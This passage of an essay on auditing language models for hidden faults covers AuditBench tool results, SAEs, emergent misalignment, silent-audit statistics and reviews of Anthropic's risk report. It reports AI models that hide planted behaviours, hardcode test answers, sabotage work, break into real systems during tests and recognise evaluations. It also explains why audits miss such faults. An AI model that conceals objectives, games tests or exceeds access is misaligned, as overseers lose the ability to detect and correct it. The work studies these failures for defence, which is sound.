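The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model and add to the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 tool configurations it had at least one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten behaviours that the target model might have. An LLM judge counted the audit as a success if any of the ten matched the planted one. There were 16 runs for each combination of target model and tool configuration, or 11,648 audits in total.

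| Added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with a second model setting the scene | 53.2% |
| Replies that the auditor begins, with a second model writing the beginnings | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
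| Steering the target model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues a piece of plain text instead of answering a user. The most successful tool had a second model write up to 100 varied openings at a time and gave the agent all the results. When the agent had to write its own openings, text completion did no better than chat.

SAEs helped little with any of the four types of target model, but Sheshadri and colleagues tested only one way of using them. The agent received a filtered list of labels for latents that were active on 50 general prompts, and it couldn't run the SAE on prompts of its own. The list also didn't show which latents were more active in the target than in the original Llama model. An auditor learns little from a latent about computer code if it is just as active in a model without the planted behaviour. Jiang and colleagues relied on that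 kind of contrast when they compared chatbots.

The best tool's advantage also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall score of 58.0% therefore implies a score of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own fault may well generate another when given an empty prompt, and few real faults will come with such documents. On the conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

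### The anti-regulation model

Sheshadri and colleagues' strongest evidence for SAEs comes from a document-trained model that expresses scepticism of AI regulation when specific legislation comes up. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE. The SAE helped because the list included latents about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked the model about AI policy until its answers showed the bias.

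Other tools did even better on the same model. Agents that could question an activation oracle succeeded in 14 runs. Text completion and prefilled replies, both used with a second model's help, each succeeded in 15. An auditor with any of these tools would have had little need for the SAE here.

The rise from one run to eight is also weaker evidence than it seems in isolation. If the SAE made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would appear in about 0.8% of such comparisons, but the researchers had 56 models to choose an example from. Luck is a less likely explanation because the latents were obviously relevant. Still, this model was one of 12, covering six of the behaviours, that the researchers had used to tune their tools, for instance to decide how strictly to filter the list of latents.

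The overall results include the same 12 models, so they mix development data with test data. Separate scores for the other 44 models would have been better. The mixing probably raises the tools' scores a little relative to plain chat, which had nothing to tune, so it can't explain why SAEs did so poorly overall.

### From a clue to the right hypothesis

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. In one of these tests, an LLM judge that knew the planted behaviour read each piece of output and decided whether it pointed to that behaviour. Some tools that produced good evidence in such tests hardly helped the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

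One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to particular test cases and presenting it as a complete solution. The SAE turned up a closely related latent, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. They didn't check whether the model's code solved the problem or only returned the expected answers, so they failed to identify the behaviour.

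The label looks like a strong clue only to someone who already knows the planted behaviour, because it could equally describe a model that is good at programming contests. A judge that knows the behaviour will therefore tend to overrate a tool's value for discovery, as with the "Q/A transition points" label for an organised tone.

The gap also appears with tools other than SAEs. Petri's reports on another model plainly described enthusiasm that grew during the conversation, but agents mistook it for flattery and missed the planted behaviour. Agents also neglected good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a second model, they never used it.

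A tool can even lead an agent to miss behaviours it would have found by itself. With Petri's reports, agents identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But they identified excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the reports questioned the target model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that other agents almost never raised.

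It is fair to count this against a tool, because an auditor needs the right hypothesis and not just a relevant clue. But the result also depends on the agent. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and a stronger model might have inferred cheating from the clue about programming contests. Researchers should report whether the evidence was in the tool's output and whether the investigator reached the right conclusion. A better agent may be enough if the evidence was there, but otherwise the tool has to change.

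### What ten guesses reward

AuditBench gives an agent full credit for finding the planted behaviour, even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, a list of ten would succeed 40% of the time. An agent that knew the 14 behaviours could ignore the target model, name the same ten every time and succeed in 71% of audits, more than the real agent did with any of the tools. The real agent didn't have that list, so its successes are still informative, but they don't show that an auditor could act on its reports.

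That leniency is reasonable for discovery, as long as someone tests all ten guesses afterwards. It would be less reasonable if the tests were expensive or if a false accusation might lead a developer to delay a release. AuditBench can't measure how often false accusations would happen, because every one of its models has a planted fault.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included models with no planted behaviour. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and added two versions without sabotage training. A researcher had two hours to tell them apart using the results of an automated red-teaming agent. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for all three saboteurs and below 50% for both of the others. With only five models, random guessing between the two options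 for each would get them all right one time in 32.

On its own, the red-teaming agent exposed only one saboteur, in both its overall report and its average scores. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when the agent combined thousands of them. The human auditor recovered it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Good evidence again failed to reach the conclusion, but here it was lost in summarising rather than in interpretation.

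Scoring against an answer key that contains only the planted fault can also count a true discovery as wrong. In an earlier version of AuditBench, a mistake in the training data caused some models to finish their reply and then write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled. An agent that reported this real fault would have received no credit. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

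### A latent that became a detector

An AuditBench run ends once the agent has named its suspicions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) went further with one latent, which they found by exploration and then tested as a detector. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, examines why narrow training on bad examples can make a model malicious in general. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice in a single subject. One version, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

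The researchers ran an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much more active they had become on 44 test prompts. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 to see which made it misbehave. The most effective latent was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they labelled it "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original model malicious, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. The researchers already knew about the misbehaviour, but they hadn't specified in advance that a villainous character was involved.

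The increase in the latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored zero on the main test for misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the main test didn't detect a problem until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

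The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had ranked the latents using nine of the misaligned models. They were partly testing the detector on the data they had used to choose it. The results on cheating and on small shares of bad data are more convincing, since those models weren't used in the ranking. Even so, the models with 5% bad data had not visibly misbehaved, so it isn't clear whether the latent gave an early warning or a false alarm. A developer who wanted to rely on it would have to choose a cut-off and measure how often harmless fine-tuning exceeds it. The latent would then be used for measurement, so Peng and colleagues' tolerance for unreliable latents would no longer apply.

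The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit, because they already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that reliably produced it. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent was still among the top 100, so a patient auditor might have noticed it without those prompts. Unlike AuditBench's agent, that auditor would have been able to compare the model with the version before fine-tuning.

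### How planted faults differ from natural ones

The faults in the OpenAI models fall between planted and natural. The researchers chose the bad advice used in training, but they didn't directly train the broader malicious behaviour that followed. Most planted behaviours come from training on the behaviour itself, which may leave unusually clear traces inside the model.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 such models with those of the originals on text unrelated to the planted behaviours. An agent that saw the differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning much better than agents that could only prompt the model. The researchers think these traces fundamentally limit how realistic the models are, because ordinary training is more varied and should leave weaker, more scattered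 traces. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning data.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method used to plant a behaviour affects auditing. They used seven training methods to plant three behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often across methods, in most cases to within six percentage points. Tools that read or alter activations still did far better on some versions than on others, and the method that produced the easiest models to audit differed between behaviours.

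Behaviours were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. They were usually much harder to find in models that learned them by imitating another model's replies. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The models tested had only about a billion parameters, so the exact pattern may not hold for larger ones. Even so, researchers who test a tool on models trained in only one way can't tell how much of its score depends on the training method.

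Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make a tool look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. The models' chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original's, and their written reasoning scored only 47% for similarity to the original's. They retrained the same rules with a gentler method, which repaired much of the damage. Results from the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into the words they would produce, improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability.

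So the realism problem doesn't always raise the tools' scores, and researchers can't correct for it by simply lowering every score. They can at least check whether retraining damaged the model. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their retrained models and found that they kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions but sometimes went off topic or invented facts.

Researchers can also test the tools on faults that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd replies from open models, mostly to prompts from real users, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, 26 of 30 replies from Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one reply,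 so the original names were apparently the cause.

They then showed an agent the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. On 1,294 such questions about Gemma, they gave the agent an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. None of these tools helped. The agent's AUC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero.

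Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the contrast with planted faults. A planted behaviour can appear in the activations as something absent from the prompt, such as a secret word, while a natural behaviour is more likely to depend on something in the prompt. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them.

This experiment tested whether tools help an agent judge a hypothesis, not find one. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that finding one is usually the hard part. In one of their examples, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts that a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions suggested the model was treating the user as Russian. This led Anthropic's researchers to training examples in which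 somebody had translated the prompts but not the replies. When Karvonen and colleagues described only the symptom to two older Claude models, the models named this cause among their first three guesses in 16 of 20 attempts.

That is a good argument for asking a language model first when the auditor already has a symptom to explain. The argument is weaker when nobody has noticed the symptom. Karvonen and colleagues accept that searching many transcripts for anything unusual is a different job.

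*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) tests a decomposition method on both kinds of fault. The method learns components that several models share, then trains a second SAE on whatever those components can't reconstruct in a new model. In all six tests with planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, the top-ranked latent matched the objective. An ordinary SAE failed to do this on Mistral, the only one of the two target models where the paper compared the two methods. On an unmodified Qwen model, the new method found a group of latents about emergency powers and law and order, and steering them changed how the model handled political questions.

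The planted tests suited this method because the comparison models lack the planted objective. A natural fault may be present in all of them. If every model in the comparison flatters its users, the shared components will probably capture the flattery, leaving none for the second SAE to detect. The Qwen result also can't be checked against a known answer. It shows that Qwen differs from four other models, but not which of them, if any, has the fault.

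Known faults that arose naturally could make these tests more realistic. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used two such faults alongside seven AuditBench models. Its method trains a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on examples of a behaviour, on the theory that a model will learn the behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. One of the natural faults was Qwen3.6's tendency to claim it had run code when it couldn't. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. Angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model, stayed at zero.

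This method needs examples of the behaviour, so it can detect known concepts but can't discover new ones. Researchers could still use the same two faults to test discovery tools, by giving an investigator the models without saying what is wrong with them. However, researchers know about these faults only because somebody has already found them. A large automated search for revealing prompts found the tendency to claim to run code, so a benchmark built from such cases would favour tools that find the same kinds of fault.

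## What an audit that finds nothing shows

Suppose an auditor searches a new model with several tools but confirms no hypothesis about a serious fault. What this result means depends on how likely the search was to find such a fault if the model had one.

An audit that finds nothing is the hardest case for the view that we should judge discovery tools by their hypotheses, because a record of confirmed hypotheses leaves out the faults a tool missed. An auditor who wants to declare a model free of faults needs to know the tool's detection rate, which is the share of faulty models in which it finds the fault. Researchers can measure this rate only on models with known faults.

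### From a detection rate to a probability

Suppose that before an audit, the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a certain kind of fault. The tool finds such faults half the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 20 have the fault. The tool finds it in ten of them and reports nothing on the other 90 models, ten of which are faulty. An audit that finds nothing therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 10/90, or about 11%.

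If p is the chance of a fault before the audit and s is the detection rate, the chance after a silent audit is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

| Detection rate | Chance of a fault after a silent audit, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

To bring the chance down to 1%, the tool would have to find about 96% of faults.

The 20% is a guess, and people will disagree about it. Someone who started at 50% would end up at 33%, and someone who started at 5% would end up at 2.6%. But an audit that finds nothing multiplies everyone's odds of a fault by the same factor, 1 − s. Reporting the detection rate is therefore more useful than reporting a final probability, because readers can apply the rate to their own starting estimate.

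Discovery tools almost always return something. An AuditBench agent always lists ten guesses, and a comparison of two chatbots always has some latent that differs most. An audit finds nothing only after someone has followed up the leads and rejected them, so the detection rate has to cover the whole procedure. Suppose a tool produces a usable clue for 70% of faults, the auditor interprets 80% of those clues correctly, and a true hypothesis has a 90% chance of passing confirmation. The overall detection rate is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. Checking only whether the tool's output contained a usable clue would give 70%.

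False alarms also make an audit that finds nothing less reassuring. If the procedure flagged 30% of sound models, a model with no reported faults would still have a 15% chance of having one, instead of 11%.

### How precisely anyone knows the rate

If an auditor's procedure finds seven of 14 planted behaviours (the number in AuditBench), the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 23% to 77%. The chance that a model has a fault after an audit finds nothing could then be anywhere from 5% to 16%. Even finding all 14 would show only that the detection rate is probably above 81%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 95%, the procedure would have to find all of 59 different planted behaviours. Planting the same 14 in more models wouldn't help much, because it would reveal little about how well the procedure finds other behaviours.

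These intervals also assume that the planted faults are a random sample of the faults in real models, which they aren't. AuditBench showed that even among planted faults, the rate can depend heavily on how the researchers planted them. It would be better to give a separate rate for each kind of fault and acknowledge that some kinds have no rate.

### Running the same tool again

A tool is usually good at finding some faults and bad at finding others, and repeating the run doesn't change that. Ten runs that find nothing are therefore much weaker evidence against a fault than they would be if each run had its own 50% chance of finding any fault. In each column below, a single run finds half of all faults on average, and the chance of a fault is 20% before the first run.

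| Silent runs | Every fault has a 50% chance of discovery in each run | Half the faults have a 90% chance, the rest 10% | The tool always finds half the faults and never finds the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4.2% | 11.1% |

In the middle case, one run that finds nothing nearly rules out the easy faults. If the model does have a fault, there is a 90% chance that it is a hard one, so another run will probably miss it too. An auditor who multiplied the probabilities as if the runs were independent would report 0.02% after ten runs, but the correct figure is 4.2%.

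A second tool helps if it finds faults that the first one misses. Suppose the first tool finds 50% of faults and the second finds 40% of the rest. Together they find 70%, and if neither finds anything, the chance of a fault falls to 7%. If the second tool finds only a tenth of the faults the first one missed, the chance is still 10%, even if the second tool performs well alone. Researchers can measure how much a second tool adds by recording which planted faults each tool misses, as well as how many.

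Anthropic missed an incident this way in 2026. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan relied on an agentic search, which overlooked one set of transcripts. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it.

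Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this pass flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Checking that a search recovers known cases is good practice, and few audits that find nothing include such a check. But finding all four known incidents is consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident might have been harder to spot. Claude was never shown the 98% of transcripts that the first pass dropped. This search was also easier than most alignment audits, because Anthropic already knew what kind of event it was looking for.

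### Concepts missing from the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder can repeatedly miss the same fault because it has no latent for that fault. Auditing more replies can compensate for a weak latent, as the earlier calculation showed, but not for a missing one.

Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from an SAE. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. (Peng is also the lead author of the defence of SAEs as discovery tools.) They assume that a language model represents a text as a sum of basic features, of which only a few are active at once. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE with too few latents for all the features recovers approximately the most common ones in its training data. A larger SAE also recovers rarer features. The theory predicts that an SAE with 65,536 latents will have no latent for the 200,000th most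 common concept.

Whether an SAE has a latent for a concept depends on how common the concept is in the SAE's training text, which may differ from how often the chatbot expresses it. An SAE trained on web text may well have a latent for praise of a government, even if the chatbot praises one in only 1 of 5,000 replies. It is less likely to have a latent for a model planning how to get through an audit, since people rarely write about that.

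An SAE also can't separate two features that always occur together. Suppose a chatbot recommends one brand whenever a user asks about running shoes, and never otherwise. An SAE trained only on the chatbot's activations in conversations like these could use one latent for both the subject and the recommendation. The latent's label might just be "running shoes", which would give an auditor no reason to look further.

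An audit can miss a concept even when the SAE's dictionary seems to include it, because a narrower latent can absorb a broader one. For example, the "maths" latent may stay inactive on a text about algebra because the "algebra" latent already includes the maths direction. Chanin and colleagues, who named this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024), attribute it to the pressure to use few latents, since training rewards the SAE for reconstructing the text with one latent instead of two. An auditor who sees that the "flattery" latent is inactive might therefore report that there is no flattery, when a narrower latent for praising users' poems has absorbed it.

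Larger SAEs may partly solve this problem. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, and checked whether they recovered both general and specific concepts in hierarchies of prefixes, geography and species. At every level, SAEs of one of the two largest sizes recovered the concepts best. In some cases a general concept became harder to find as the SAE grew, then easier again. However, the theory requires a suitable level of sparsity, and the concepts in these hierarchies are much more familiar than a hidden behaviour is likely to be.

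### Many dictionaries for one model

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets each SAE's starting values. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents had a counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed.

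This would not worry political scientists much, since they accept that several different codebooks can be useful for the same texts. By this standard, an auditor who gets a good hypothesis from one SAE doesn't need to find it in a second, because the evidence for it comes from the fresh replies. Paulo and Belrose similarly treat SAE latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

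The same result refutes a claim of completeness. If one SAE has a latent for a real concept and a second has no corresponding latent, the second's list is incomplete, and an auditor who had trained only the second would have no way of knowing that.

The theory of atomic features challenges the idea that SAEs are this arbitrary. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method, the overlap was mostly zero and never more than 15%. These experiments used embedding models and varied the SAEs' size or training text, so they don't contradict the 30% figure, but they suggest that SAEs find something real about the representations.

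Even if that is right, it gives little reason to conclude that a model is safe when an audit finds nothing. The theory predicts that SAEs will learn the same common concepts, so two SAEs can overlap closely and both lack the rare concept that matters. No one knows how many features a model has in total, either. Training another SAE with a new seed is still more useful than rerunning the old one, since some of its latents will be new, but both are likely to miss the rarest concepts.

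### What behavioural tests can rule out

Many audits examine only what a model writes or does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no such audit can verify the absence of a hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective whenever it is tested will produce the same record as a model that never had one. The audit will never detect the concealed objective, so finding nothing does not change the odds that a model is hiding one.

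They consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has a capability, or for setting limits on its bias, but not for showing that it has no hidden objectives and does not deceive. They are concerned that governments have begun to ask for assurance about hidden objectives and deception. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, and found that the most demanding ones depend on evidence that outside evaluators can't obtain with their current access. They call the result fragile assurance, meaning a claim that may be true but that an independent party can't check or that goes further than the evidence supports.

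One objection is that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices based on tests and a structured safety argument, without proof that nothing can go wrong. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they will meet. We don't have comparable knowledge about frontier AI models.

Their argument is conclusive only for a model that conceals perfectly. A real model would have to recognise every test and never make a mistake, so a behavioural search will usually have some chance of success. Agents that could only chat with AuditBench's models still exposed some of the behaviours, even though the models had been trained not to confess. Behavioural evidence can therefore lower the probability of a hidden objective, but it can't verify that there isn't one. It is hard to estimate how much the probability falls,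 because researchers can't easily build test models that hide objectives too well for known methods to detect.

Looking inside the model doesn't remove the difficulty. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a developer supports a claim with three further kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would reproduce all three. The claim has to concern a property that the verifier can test on held-out examples, such as refusing to give detailed help with biological weapons. Because the pilot would measure a named concept, it could greatly improve the evidence about known dangers, but it wouldn't find an objective that nobody had thought to name.

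They also acknowledge that a probe could pass its test without tracking what matters, which would replace one fragile assurance with another. They guard against this by requiring three methods to agree, which works only to the extent that the methods fail on different models. They would reconsider their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence. This is a reasonable test because it amounts to asking for a high detection rate.

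Models that recognise tests make the problem more pressing. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools judged whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The investigator found this in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

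The size of that effect matters more than the 43%. If the model hid a fault in a random 43% of transcripts, the auditor would lose less than half of the evidence and could make up for it by running more tests. But the most dangerous scenarios may also be the ones that look most like tests. If the model hid the fault in all of those, running more of them would reveal nothing. The awareness might also have made no difference to safety, since a model can take a test into account without trying to deceive.

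### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers have to draw conclusions from searches that find nothing, whether or not they know the detection rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning serious misalignment that shows up across many situations and that the company has not discovered. The report supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way Anthropic trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment. It says that two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

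Whether the four reasons add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. If each halved the odds independently, together they would cut them to a sixteenth, but if all four failed on the same models, the odds would fall only by half. Some overlap seems likely. If earlier models seemed safe partly because similar assessments found nothing wrong with them, the company's experience with those models has the same blind spots as the assessments.

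Anthropic acknowledges some of these weaknesses. It says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than it expects. It also argues separately that catastrophic harm from undiscovered misalignment would be at least somewhat likely to be mitigated, so its case doesn't depend entirely on having found nothing.

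METR published its assessment of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

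That last doubt concerns the detection rate. If Anthropic would have written much the same report about more dangerous models, its reassuring conclusion is little evidence of whether these models are dangerous. METR could still agree that the risk was low, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect even if an audit has missed its faults. But that reason gets weaker as models become more capable, and audit methods don't get better at finding faults just because the models improve.

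Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, though METR says that the company made no redactions and that no conclusions changed. The internal version included examples, left out of the public one, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. An outside reader of an audit that found nothing may be missing similar evidence.

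Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing such claims. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether models do well on alignment benchmarks because training has taught them to game the tests. Cotra adds that companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove. A published detection rate would at least be such a claim, because another team could plant new faults and see whether the procedure finds them.

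### Writing up a silent search

An audit that finds nothing is most informative about behaviours that somebody named in advance. If careful coders read n randomly chosen replies and find no examples of a behaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 3/n of replies. Finding none in 3,000 replies would support a limit of one in 1,000. If the coders catch only a share r of cases, the limit becomes 3/(nr), so coders who catch 80% would need to read 3,750 replies to support the same limit. The limit holds only for the kind of prompts that the auditor sampled, and only if the model doesn't change its behaviour when it detects a test.

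There is no such limit for behaviours that nobody named. The auditor can report only what the search covered and how well the same procedure does on known faults. With invented figures, a responsible statement might read:

> The search compared 10,000 English chat replies from each version of the model, using an SAE and a language-model search. It confirmed no harmful differences between the versions. In blind tests, the same procedure found 24 of 30 planted faults that appeared in at least 1% of replies, and 3 of 30 that appeared in fewer than one reply in 1,000. It raised no false alarms on 20 models without planted faults. The search did not cover other languages, long agent tasks, or faults that both versions share, and it does not show that the model has no hidden objectives.

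The detection rate is 80% for common faults (95% interval 61–92%) and 10% for rare ones (2–27%). After an audit that finds nothing, a reader who began with a 20% chance of a common fault should lower it to about 5%. The same starting estimate for a rare fault should drop only to about 18%, a difference readers couldn't see from "no faults found" alone.

The auditor should also report how many leads they didn't have time to follow up, since an unexamined latent hasn't been shown to be harmless. The blind tests should use the same prompts, budget and staff as the real audit. If a team spends a week on each planted fault and an afternoon on the new model, the detection rate in the tests will be higher than in the audit.
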